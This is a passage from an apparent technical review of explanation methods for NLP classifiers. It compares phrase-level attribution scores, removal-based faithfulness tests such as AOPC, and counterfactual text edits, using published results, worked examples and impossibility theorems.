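Phrase length could explain some of these results. Scattering eight words garbles a sentence more than scattering two, and Chen and colleagues mention that both HEDGE and ACD can pick very long phrases. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that shuffles random phrases of the same length. The cohesion score also covers only one phrase per text, so it doesn't test whether the rest of the hierarchy is right.

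In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rank the groups from all levels together by score. Their program removes the groups in that order, skipping any that would exceed the permitted number of words. If it may remove four words and the highest-scoring group has three, it can then remove only a single word.

Averaged over two datasets, occlusion scored an AOPC of 52.5 percentage points on this test, and a hierarchy built from occlusion scores reached 63.6. Some of that gain is almost automatic. Each group's score is the fall in probability when the program blanks it out, which is nearly what the test measures, so a method with more groups to choose from has a better chance of finding a large fall. A full hierarchy for a 20-word text has 39 groups, compared with 20 single words for occlusion.

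Ju and colleagues checked this by merging groups at random. Random merging did slightly better than single words on SST-2, a set of film review sentences, and hardly any better on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Merging the groups with the strongest interactions beat random merging on both. This is fairly good evidence that the choice of groups matters, because the scoring and the number of words removed stayed the same.

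### LIME at the bottom and LIME at the top

The published results disagree most about LIME. Chen and colleagues put it far behind every other method on BERT. An earlier preprint by Ju and colleagues put it slightly ahead of HEDGE, with an average of 56.2 against 54.7 across SST-2 and MNLI, deletion and padding, and k values of 10 and 20. The disagreement remains within a single setting. The table gives AOPC for BERT on SST-2 after deleting the top 20% of words.

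| Method | Chen and colleagues | Ju and colleagues, preprint | Ju and colleagues, published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| Occlusion | 0.464 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| L-Shapley | 0.435 | 0.456 | 0.456 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.497 | 0.558 |

L-Shapley estimates Shapley values using only nearby words. The teams' figures for the first three methods differ by less than 0.05, though that is enough to move L-Shapley from below HEDGE to above it. LIME's figure more than triples from one team to the other.

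Several differences in set-up are too small or too general to explain this. Both teams used the base version of BERT, with accuracies of 92.4% and 91.7%. Chen and colleagues used the test sentences, while Ju and colleagues used the development sentences. Ju and colleagues also tested HEDGE on groups of words from all levels, not just on single words, but that can't change LIME's score.

The way each team ran LIME is a more likely cause. LIME's scores depend on how many altered copies of the text it makes and how much more weight it gives to copies close to the original. The published version by Ju and colleagues reports using 2,000 copies per text and setting the kernel width, which controls this weighting, to 25. Chen and colleagues don't report their settings. They suggest that LIME can't fully interpret a network as deep as BERT, but it also did well on BERT in tests by Hase and colleagues,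 where it beat the other methods that rank words. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, LIME scored 0.444 on an LSTM and 0.473 on a convolutional network, both older designs. Too few copies, or a mismatch between LIME's words and the pieces into which BERT splits them, could produce such a low score on BERT alone. This is a guess without a rerun, but the score of 0.134 is poor evidence against LIME.

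LIME's score in the published version is probably too high. Ju and colleagues built a hierarchy on LIME and reported whichever of its levels did best on the test. To make the comparison fair, they ran plain LIME ten times and reported the best result. LIME makes its copies at random, so choosing the best run after seeing the results inflates its score. LIME's average rose from 56.2 to 62.5, while the figures for HEDGE and the other older methods did not change.

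### A word among padding

HEDGE's success on its own test is also surprising because its word scores come from showing BERT one word at a time. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, scores from showing BERT a phrase alone agreed with people's ratings much less closely than SOC scores did.

HEDGE replaces all the other words with padding, so the word keeps its position and the text keeps its length, whereas Jin and colleagues gave the predictor only the phrase. BERT may respond differently to "bad" by itself and to "bad" among nineteen padding symbols. HEDGE also uses probabilities, while Jin and colleagues used unnormalised scores. With two labels, converting a difference between scores into a probability doesn't change how the words rank, so it could affect a correlation with ratings but not the AOPC.

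The tests differ even more. People rated phrases of many lengths, while Chen and colleagues removed single words. A method can identify the most important fifth of a sentence's words and still give the phrase "not a bad" a score no reader would agree with. HEDGE's AOPC is therefore a reason to trust its choice of words to delete, but not its phrase scores, which come from the same procedure but were not tested this way.

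### Three methods, three winners

A word's occlusion score is how much the model's output falls when that word alone is removed. In the "not a bad film" example, occlusion was certain to score best because the test repeated its calculation. In their paper on logic traps, Ju and colleagues argue that all such tests are circular in this way. They say a removal test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how similar another method is to the test, not how faithful that method is.

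They demonstrated this with three methods on a BERT classifier for SST-2. Occlusion deleted each word, Marg replaced each word with likely substitutes from BERT and averaged the results, and HEDGE padded everything except the word being scored. The tests changed 20% of the words. AUC is the area under the curve of the probability as the program changes more words, so a lower value is better except in the last row.

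| Test | Occlusion | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, top words deleted (higher is better) | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| AUC, top words deleted (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| AOPC, top words replaced (higher is better) | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| AUC, top words replaced (lower is better) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| AOPC, unimportant words padded (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
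| AUC, unimportant words padded (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each method does best on the tests that change words the way it does. HEDGE scores worst in the first four rows and best in the two that Ju and colleagues designed to suit it. Chen and colleagues had noticed a milder form of this problem when occlusion sometimes beat HEDGE with only a few words removed, and they suspected that the test matched the way occlusion picks words.

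The charge is a convincing reason to discount small differences between methods, such as HEDGE's lead of 0.015 over occlusion, but a less convincing reason to give up removal tests. When the test removes several words, it no longer repeats occlusion's calculation. Removing both "superb" and "excellent" from a review may reverse the label even if occlusion scores each near zero. A method that ranks the two words highest would then rightly do better on the test than occlusion.

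Ju and colleagues still used AOPC in their later work on hierarchies, though they concede that it tends to favour methods based on erasing words. They defended the choice by testing with both deletion and padding, and by pointing out that they had changed how to group words, not how to score them. This defence works for the comparison with random merging, where any bias towards erasure applies to both sides, but is weaker for comparisons between occlusion and methods that never erase anything.

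Hase and colleagues had a program search directly for the words whose removal lowers the probability most. They also used a second measure, sufficiency, which keeps only the chosen words and measures how far the probability falls, so lower is better. With roughly 1,000 runs of the predictor per text, trying random sets of words beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. A search that repeatedly swapped words in and out did better still. A good score on these tests therefore shows that a set of words has a large effect when kept or removed, but the method that chose them may not measure each word's contribution well.

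### Teaching the predictor about blanks

Removal tests, like the scores they test, also have the problem of using inputs unlike the model's training data. Removing a fifth of a sentence's words may lower the probability because evidence is missing or because the remaining text is unusual. Hase and colleagues argue that their objection to importance scores therefore applies equally to the tests.

They compared five ways of removing words from texts by deleting the same random words with each and measuring the predictor's accuracy. Because the missing words were the same, they attributed any difference in accuracy to the strangeness of the resulting text. Accuracy was highest when they used BERT's own mask symbol, which it saw during its original training, or made the network ignore the missing positions. Filling the gaps with likely words, as Marg does, often left accuracy more than ten points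 below that of the best method, possibly because the new words added evidence of their own. On SST-2, setting a missing word's embedding to zero gave accuracy up to 10.45 points lower than using the mask symbol.

That last result matters for HEDGE, which uses padding both to score words and in the log-odds test. Ballestero Ribó (2025) notes in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* that for BERT a zero embedding is equivalent to padding, so the word scores and the test both depend on one of the more unusual inputs available.

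Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the predictor on incomplete texts. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label and 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average on ordinary texts and rose by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. The four ways of removing words that they retested no longer differed much. They did not retest filling the gaps with likely words because it would have taken too much computation.

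Retraining changed the removal scores a great deal. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the best random sets of words lowered the predicted probability by an average of 55.8 points for the standard predictor and 31.6 for the retrained one. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs had made it easier to find words whose removal lowered the probability.

The 24-point difference does not isolate that effect, though, because the retrained predictor has also learned to classify texts from a few remaining words and so may depend less on any particular one. Retraining also doesn't help someone who has to explain a predictor already in use, because the explanation would describe the new predictor. In that case, the mask symbol is the better choice, and repeating the test with a second kind of removal would show whether the ranking of methods depends on how words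 are removed.

### Scores that can only grow

Ballestero Ribó's thesis extends removal tests from words to phrases. It uses them on Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG), a method that scores the phrases in a grammatical tree. For each phrase S, IDG follows a straight path from an empty baseline b to the real text x and averages how fast the probability changes in the direction of the phrase:

IDG(S) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(b + α(x − b)) · z_S / ‖z_S‖ dα

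Here f is the probability of the predicted label, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. The vector z_S contains the differences between text and baseline for the words in S and zeros for all other words. IDG then turns the absolute values into shares, called dividends, that add up to one:

d(S) = |IDG(S)| / Σ_T |IDG(T)|

The importance of a phrase is the sum of its own dividend and the dividends of all the phrases and words inside it. The sign of IDG(S) shows whether the phrase supports the prediction.

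Suppose each word's embedding in "not a bad film" is at distance 1 from the baseline, and the words' Integrated Gradients are 0.60, 0, −0.30 and 0.05. These add up to 0.35, the rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.85.

| Phrase | IDG | Dividend | Importance with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.60 | 0.47 | +0.47 |
| a | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| bad | −0.30 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| film | 0.05 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
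| a bad film | −0.14 | 0.11 | −0.39 |
| not a bad film | 0.18 | 0.14 | +1.00 |

Ignoring the sign, a phrase never scores lower than a phrase inside it, and the whole text always scores 1. The formula doesn't support Ballestero Ribó's description of the dividend as a measure of interaction. Because the direction z_S stays the same along the path, IDG(S) equals the sum of the words' Integrated Gradients divided by the length of z_S. For "a bad film" that is −0.25/√3. Two phrases whose words have the same scores and distances get the same dividend, even if the words interact in only one of the phrases.

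To test the phrases, Ballestero Ribó stretches each tree so that all its branches have the same depth. Every level then divides the whole text into phrases. At each level, the program rescales the scores to add up to one, replaces all phrases above a threshold with padding, and measures the fall in probability. It repeats this for thresholds from 0 to 1 and takes the area under the resulting curve. A second test keeps only the phrases above the threshold. The average over levels gives more weight to levels that many texts reach and less to levels with long phrases:

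weight = (number of texts that reach the level) / (average share of the text covered by its longest phrase)

The predictor was a BERT model that detected hate speech in social media posts with 90.3% accuracy. Higher is better in every column of the table. The last column measures plausibility, based on agreement with the words that annotators had marked.

| Scores | Important text removed | Only important text kept | Agreement with annotators |
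|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values), words | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients, words | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| IDG, words | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| IDG, phrases | 0.13 | 0.72 | – |

For single words, IDG agrees best with annotators but does worst on both removal tests. Its results are better for phrases, which Ballestero Ribó takes as a sign that IDG's phrase scores capture more of what the predictor depends on.

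Part of the improvement comes from the test itself. At the top level, the whole post is one phrase with a score of 1. Every threshold removes all of it in one test and keeps all of it in the other, so any method would get the best possible result for keeping text. At lower levels, removing a five-word phrase usually weakens the prediction more than removing one word. The weights reduce the influence of the upper levels but don't equalize the amount of text removed.

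Another problem is that the thresholds make the area depend on how unequal the scores are as well as on their order. For example, four words with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 are in the same order as four with scores of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, but the program removes the top word at every threshold up to 0.4 in the first case and only up to 0.28 in the second. AOPC avoids this by fixing the share of words to remove.

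Ballestero Ribó tested no other method on phrases and used only one dataset, which the thesis acknowledges as a limitation. A stronger test would remove the same number of words for every method, as Ju and colleagues do with their groups, and include the same tree with randomly assigned scores.

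## When the edit and the scores disagree

A minimal edit may leave unchanged the words that score highest for the same prediction. The two explanations can both be right, because scores measure the effect of words already in the text, while an edit can add new ones. Even when both concern the same words, they may explain different things about the prediction.

### "Dull plot awful acting"

A hypothetical classifier labels the review "dull plot awful acting" NEGATIVE, with a margin of 2.5 over POSITIVE. Removing either "dull" or "awful" lowers the margin to 2. Removing both lowers it to −1, so the label becomes POSITIVE. The words "plot" and "acting" have no effect.

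| Method | "dull" | "awful" | Sum | Both as one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Words shown alone | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3.5 |

The interaction between the two words is 2.5 − 2 − 2 + (−1) = −2.5. It is negative because each word adds less when the other is already there.

Deleting both scored words flips the label and changes two of the four words, so the edit size is 0.5. Inserting the rating "9/10" also flips the label, lowering the margin by 4 to −1.5, but changes only one word, so the edit size is 0.25. A search for the smallest edit would therefore return "dull plot awful acting 9/10", which leaves both scored words unchanged.

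This edit and the occlusion scores are both correct, but each can lead a reader to a false conclusion about changes it didn't test. A reader who saw only the edit might conclude that the classifier ignores the adjectives, although the review would be positive without them. With only the scores, a reader might add them up, expect a margin of 1.5 after deleting both words, and wrongly predict that the label would stay negative. The scores also give no indication that a rating would matter.

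### Two words that do the same job

Redundant evidence creates a gap between a group's score and the sum of its words' scores, and the direction of the gap depends on how the scores were computed. The group's score is 2.5 above the sum with occlusion and 2.5 below it when words are shown alone. Both gaps reverse for "not good", where the words support the prediction only in combination.

A hierarchy shows the gap if it contains the right group of words. "Dull" and "awful" aren't next to each other, so a tree of continuous phrases can join them only in a phrase that also contains "plot". With occlusion, "dull plot" and "awful acting" would each score 0.5, and the whole review would score 3.5. A reader could see from these scores that the two halves overlap, but in a long review the overlap would be as hard to trace as the effect of a distant "not".

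No pair of word scores can match all three deletions. The scores would have to be 0.5 each to match the single deletions, but add up to 3.5 to match the double one. The best compromise is 1.33 for each word, which is wrong by 0.83 for every deletion. Keeping each word at 0.5 and adding a pair score of 2.5, counted only when both words are deleted, removes the error. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a more general result: scores for single features fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can avoid this failure.

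Shapley values can also be identical for two classifiers that require different edits. Suppose a text contains both "dull" and "awful". One classifier predicts NEGATIVE if either word is present, and another predicts it only if both are. If the output is 1 for NEGATIVE and 0 otherwise, each word's Shapley value is 0.5 for both classifiers, but flipping the label takes two deletions with the "either" classifier and one with the "both" classifier. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use an example with this structure to argue that importance weights can't convey how features affect a decision. Their argument holds for separate weights, but the interaction between the two words distinguishes the classifiers, since it is −1 for "either" and +1 for "both".

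### Taking a word out and putting one in

Replacing a word does two things at once. It removes the old word's evidence and adds the new word's evidence:

s(x) − s(x′) = [s(x) − s(x̃)] + [s(x̃) − s(x′)]

Here s is the margin, x the original text, x′ the edited text, and x̃ the text with the word blanked out. The difference s(x) − s(x̃) is the word's occlusion score, and s(x̃) − s(x′) is the effect of the new word, which no score for the original text includes.

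Suppose replacing "awful" with "superb" also lowers the margin from 2.5 to −1.5, but removing "awful" accounts for only 0.5 of the change and adding "superb" accounts for the other 3.5. An edit can therefore flip the label by changing a word with a low score. Conversely, replacing a high-scoring word with a synonym may hardly change the prediction, because the synonym can restore nearly all the evidence that the removal took away.

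The inserted "9/10" is the extreme case, because nothing is removed and the whole change of 4 comes from the new text. Only attributions for the edited review can include it, since blanking out "9/10" there returns the margin to 2.5. For any edit that inserts words, this check takes one more call to the predictor.

Another remedy is to compare the text with a different baseline. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) replaces the usual baseline with a set of inputs that get the other label. If the edited review is the baseline, "dull" and "awful" score 0 because both texts contain them, and the empty place where "9/10" could go scores 4, so the attribution agrees with the edit. In the paper's tests on three public datasets, these scores gave better guidance on what to change than existing attribution methods did, but the paper left neural networks for later work.

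The new scores agree with the edit, but they measure only the difference between the review and one particular alternative, so they no longer show that the adjectives made the review negative. To learn both things, a reader has to compute the scores against each baseline.

### Scores for one label, an edit towards another

With more than two labels, a word may support the predicted label and the contrast label equally. For example, a headline might score 5 for science and 3 for business. Removing "chip" lowers both scores by 2.5, while removing "lab" lowers only the science score, by 2.2.

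| Word removed | Science | Business | Label | Drop in science score | Drop in science minus business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 3 | science | – | – |
| chip | 2.5 | 0.5 | science | 2.5 | 0 |
| lab | 2.8 | 3 | business | 2.2 | 2.2 |

An attribution for the science score ranks "chip" first, but the edit towards business deletes "lab". Attributing the difference between the science and business scores instead removes the disagreement. Attributing the probability of science doesn't fully remove it, because that probability also depends on every other label.

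Scores can also disagree with an edit because they explain the size of an output, while the edit explains which side of a threshold it falls on. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with three features that are each present (1) or absent (0):

output = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃

The system predicts yes if its output is at least 1. When all three features are present, the output is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The third feature has the largest value, yet it never affects the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the output is at least 1 with or without the third feature, and if neither is present, the output is 0. Changing the decision by removing features therefore requires removing both A₁ and A₂.

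Similarly, once a text classifier scores a review as clearly negative, another insult may raise that score a lot without changing the label. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists this as one of three differences between SHAP, a widely used estimate of Shapley values, and edits. The other two are that SHAP scores must add up to the output, and that they rank the features, whereas a single edit only picks out which features to change.

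That lack of a ranking matters when several edits are equally small. Inserting "9/10" and replacing "awful" with "superb" both have an edit size of 0.25, so the search may return either. The insertion leaves the scored words unchanged, while the replacement changes one of them. Whether the edit appears to disagree with the scores therefore depends partly on which one the search happens to return.

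Allowing edits only to high-scoring words would avoid this disagreement, but it would also hide the rating in this example. Asking a language model to name the decisive words before editing also sometimes made its edits flip the label less often.

### Predicting changes from the scores

These examples show how scores and edits can disagree, but not how often they do. To measure that, a study has to use the original text's scores to predict how the predictor will behave on altered texts, then run it on those texts. *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (Ye, Nair and Durrett, 2021) did this for RoBERTa models that answer questions about a passage, using changes that keep the text readable instead of blanking words out.

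One question asks whether two films are both documentaries, and the model correctly answers "yes". Integrated Gradients and DiffMask, a method that learns which words the model doesn't need, give high scores to the word "documentary" in each film's description. The model still answered "yes" when Ye and colleagues changed either or both of these words to "romance", which is evidence against the natural interpretation of the scores, that the model compares the two words.

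They built three collections of such tests:

- *Yes-or-no questions.* Each of 50 questions compares a property of two things. The team substituted other values for the property words, giving four versions of each passage, and recorded whether the answer ever changed.
- *Two-step questions.* Each of 50 questions depends on two linked facts. The team twice added a sentence that would mislead a model that attended only to the main part of the question.
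- *Misleading sentences.* An earlier project had added distracting sentences to the passages for 276 questions. The team recorded whether the model resisted all of them.

For each question, a program added up the scores of the relevant words and predicted the model's behaviour from whether the total was above a threshold. In the yes-or-no collection, for example, if the property words had a high total, the program predicted that changing them would change the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The last three methods score pairs of words, so for these the program added up the scores of all pairs that included a relevant word.

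| Basis for the prediction | Yes-or-no | Two-step | Misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| DiffMask | 66.0 | 68.0 | 57.6 |
| Archipelago (pairs) | 56.0 | 62.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention attribution (pairs) | 66.0 | 72.0 | 69.4 |
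| Layer-wise attention attribution (pairs) | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

Word scores do contain some information about the effect of realistic changes. LIME and SHAP did better than the model's confidence on all three collections, but the word scores were still wrong for about a quarter or more of the questions. These figures are probably optimistic, because Ye and colleagues chose the threshold for each method that maximized its accuracy on the same data.

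They conclude that scores for pairs suit this task better than scores for words, but the evidence depends heavily on their own layer-wise method. That method was right on 42 of the 50 yes-or-no questions, compared with 36 for the best word scores. On the two-step questions, it was right on 39, compared with 38. The other two pair methods did no better than LIME on either set.

The pair methods also measure different things. Attention attribution gradually scales up the links that pass information between words inside the network and adds up the gradients along the way. The layer-wise version does this one layer at a time, because changing the links in a lower layer also changes what the higher layers receive. Only Archipelago measures actual interactions, and it was the worst attribution method on two of the three collections. It blanks out nearly all the input, which can leave a question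 and passage that make no sense. So the study supports one way of tracing links between words, but it doesn't show that interaction scores in general predict the effect of edits.

Ye and colleagues did not test hierarchical scores, though they note that their procedure could test them. They also found that changing the order of the paragraphs often changed the answer. None of the scores could indicate this, because a word's score doesn't show what would happen if the word were somewhere else.

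### From "friend" to "woman"

Wu and colleagues deliberately looked for disagreements. Their predictor, which predicts whether two questions are duplicates, labeled "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" as duplicates with 98.2% confidence.

SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low score, yet replacing it with "woman" changed the prediction to "not duplicate". The words "in depression" had high scores, but replacing them with "suicidal" didn't change the prediction. These results are compatible because SHAP estimates the effect of removing words, while the edits replace them. "Woman" introduces a person who isn't in the other question, and "suicidal" probably keeps much of the meaning of "in depression".

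The low score for "help" was also easy to misread. Replacing "help" with "find" left the prediction at "duplicate", although finding a depressed friend is different from helping one. Replacing "help" with "play" changed the prediction, and one study participant who saw this wrongly expected "find" to change it too.

The study had 13 participants, all graduate students with experience of model explanations. In each round they saw a pair of questions, the model's prediction and the SHAP scores. They could write up to ten edits and see the model's prediction for each, and they wrote six on average. Then they guessed the model's predictions for six new edits, two from each of three sources: random Polyjuice edits, Polyjuice edits selected to contradict the SHAP scores, and edits that two other students had written to be surprising.

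For the selected Polyjuice edits, participants were wrong 45% of the time (± 6 points), only slightly better than guessing. This rate doesn't estimate how often SHAP misleads people, because Wu and colleagues chose edits to low-scoring words that changed the prediction a lot, or edits to high-scoring words that changed it little, so the scores were bound to be a poor guide. The study also had no group without SHAP scores, so we can't tell whether the scores helped or hurt.

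Its more useful finding is that in 84% of their own edits, participants changed words whose scores were in the top 15%. They rarely tested the low-scoring words, where many of the surprises lay. Showing a few edits that contradict the scores next to the scores themselves would correct this habit. The two students took one and a half to two hours to find such edits by hand for 20 pairs of questions, while Polyjuice found them automatically.

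*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested a simpler use of scores, predicting how the output changes when a feature changes. People who saw SHAP scores were right 41.4% of the time (± 6.14 points). Programs trained to make the same predictions from SHAP scores were right 52.5% to 64.9% of the time, depending on the number of training examples. Their results overlapped with those of programs given no explanation. LIME did best, likely in part because it fits the predictor's behaviour near the input, while SHAP compares the input with a baseline that may be far away.

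All three studies are from 2022 or earlier, and Ye and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used RoBERTa, so we can't apply their percentages to the language models of 2025 and 2026. But the gap between removing a word and replacing it has a mathematical cause and doesn't depend on the model's age.

### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether scores can reveal how a model would respond to a small change to the current input. Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

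The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. The family of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do.

A model with a single feature shows how the argument works. The feature's current value is 0, its baseline is 1, and the model's output changes linearly between the values in the table.

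| Feature value | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Output of model B | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Completeness requires the score to equal the output at 0 minus the output at 1, which is 0 for both models. But a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. A reader who sees only the score can't tell the two models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this construction works for any two behaviours near the input and any score, because one can adjust the model's outputs further away to produce that score. With several features, linearity lets them treat each one separately.

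They state the result in terms of a test that uses the scores to choose between behaviour 0 and behaviour 1:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the test's lowest chance of being right across all models with behaviour 0, and sensitivity is its lowest chance across all models with behaviour 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit, so no test based on these scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

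Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, so the theorem doesn't rule out that scores work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five datasets of tables and three of images, but none of text, with ten networks for each dataset. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

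They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. Checking one edit takes a single run, but a question that covers a whole range of values can take many. In one of their examples, checking whether any of ten features matters takes about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of detecting an effect.

### Two ways out

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for some continuous models, no method can give explanations that are both *recourse sensitive* and *robust*. An explanation is recourse sensitive if it points towards some change that a person could make to get the decision they want. It is robust if a small change in the input never makes it change abruptly.

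Suppose the output is x², and someone wants to raise it by at least 0.5 by moving x at most 1 in either direction. If x is above 0.25, they have to move right, and if it is below −0.25, they have to move left. Between those values, either direction works. A robust explanation has to change smoothly from negative ("left") to positive ("right"), so it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives no direction, even though either would work.

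Their image example has the same structure. A website rejects a profile picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. Darkening the background would get one rejected picture accepted, but LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced flat maps for it that gave no useful direction.

The theorem covers edits as well as scores, because the difference between the edited and original input is also a direction. Edits always point to a change that works if one is within reach, so they lose robustness. Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a circle inside which everyone gets the unwanted label. Someone just left of the centre should move left to get out, and someone just right of it should move right, so two nearly identical people get opposite advice.

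If the inputs with the desired label form a convex region, one without dents or holes, the nearest such input is always unique and the problem disappears, but few useful classifiers are that simple. Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving a set of possible changes instead of one, which makes robustness easier to achieve. For text, that means showing several edits. A jump between the edits of two similar reviews doesn't by itself show that the editing method is faulty.

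### Do the theorems cover phrase scores?

Neither theorem applies directly to words. Fokkema and colleagues assume inputs that change smoothly, but no text lies between "dull" and "superb". Their result applies to the embeddings inside a classifier, but most points between two embeddings correspond to no word. Bilodeau and colleagues also assume continuous features, though they note that their proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values. A position in a sentence can hold thousands of different words, so it seems to qualify.

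Most hierarchical scores technically fall outside the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues because they aren't complete. The scores for a word, its phrase and the whole text count the same evidence repeatedly, so they don't add up to the output. The paper extends the theorem to groups of features, but each feature in a group still has its own score. The extension does cover phrase scores calculated purely from the scores of single words. Integrated Directional Gradients is an example, since it uses only word scores and distances from the baseline.

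A simpler argument gives much the same result for the other methods. Occlusion, HEDGE and SPEX run the predictor on texts made of the original words and blanks, and a four-word review has 16 such texts. Two classifiers could agree on all 16, and so get the same scores for every word, phrase and interaction, but still disagree about "dull plot awful acting 9/10". Even a complete list of scores therefore couldn't predict the effect of adding the rating. SOC also tries other words next to the phrase, but it would include "9/10" only by chance. Contextual decomposition uses the network's internal values instead, but only for the words in the review.

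Deletions are different, because the text they leave here, "plot acting", is one of the 16 texts if the classifier treats blanks and deletions alike. The deleted pair has an occlusion score of 3.5, which correctly predicts that the margin will fall from 2.5 to −1. Phrase scores can therefore predict the effect of an edit where word scores can't, as long as the edit only deletes words and the hierarchy contains the deleted group. This isn't guaranteed for insertions and replacements.

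*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features, such as redundant words, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof requires only the Rashomon property, which means roughly that equally good models can rely on different features. One trained classifier might depend more on "dull" and another on "awful". A ranking that has to place one word above the other, and has to be the same for both classifiers, will be wrong about at least one classifier. If the edit and the scores disagree only about which of two redundant words matters more, it is safer to report the two words as a group.

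### Tracing a disagreement

Before looking for a cause, it helps to confirm that the edit flips the label and to undo any changes the flip doesn't need. Disagreements that remain usually fit one of these patterns.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting two low-scoring words flips the label, but deleting either one doesn't | Redundant evidence | Score the two words as a group and calculate their interaction |
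| The edit adds text and leaves the high-scoring words alone | The new text outweighs the old evidence | Blank out the new text in the edited version, and separately delete the high-scoring words from the original |
| Replacing a low-scoring word flips the label, or replacing a high-scoring one doesn't | The new word has its own effect | Compare the outputs for the original, the blanked and the edited text |
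| Deleting a high-scoring word brings the contrast label no closer | The scores explain only the predicted label | Recalculate them from the difference between the two labels |
| Repeated searches change different words | Several edits are equally small | Collect several edits and test each change separately |
| The scores change with the kind of blank | The predictor is reacting to an off-distribution input | Repeat the scoring with the mask symbol or with likely substitute words |

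## What people can do with each explanation

People who read explanations usually want to know more than why one text got its label. A developer may want to find a *shortcut*, a pattern that goes with the right label in the training data but fails elsewhere. A user may want to predict how the model will label the next text, or decide whether to rely on the model. Developers have used both edits and phrase scores to find shortcuts, but there is much less evidence that either helps people predict a model's labels.

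### Counting what the edits change

Several edits, including the one that lowered a review's rating from 7/10 to 4/10, led Ross and colleagues to suspect that their film review predictor relied on ratings. To check, they took the 902 edits that changed no more than 5% of a review's words and counted the tokens MiCE had removed and inserted. Very small edits are useful for this check because a tiny change can reverse the label when the predictor relies on a shortcut.

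Common words such as "the" would come first in a raw count, so they compared each token's share of the removals with its share of the original reviews:

removal ratio(t) = (removals of t / all removals) / (occurrences of t / all tokens)

If "7/10" made up 1 in 10,000 of all tokens but 1 in 100 of the removed tokens, its ratio would be 100. The ratio for insertions works the same way. (The paper's formula divides removals by the number of insertions. This is apparently a misprint, and it doesn't change the ranking.) Ross and colleagues ignored tokens that occurred fewer than ten times. The table lists the five tokens with the highest ratios.

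| Contrast label | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

When MiCE made reviews negative, four of the five tokens it removed at the highest rates were ratings. Ross and colleagues conclude that the predictor may ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating. These rates support only the weaker claim that changing the rating is sometimes enough to change the prediction. They don't show how many of the 902 edits changed a rating, and choosing very small edits favours ratings, because a rating is a single token while praise usually takes many words.

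A developer could measure how much the ratings affect the model's predictions by reversing the rating in every review that has one and counting how many predictions change. Averaging occlusion scores over many reviews could also have raised the suspicion that the model relies on ratings, since these ratings were already in the text.

### "It is interesting to note that"

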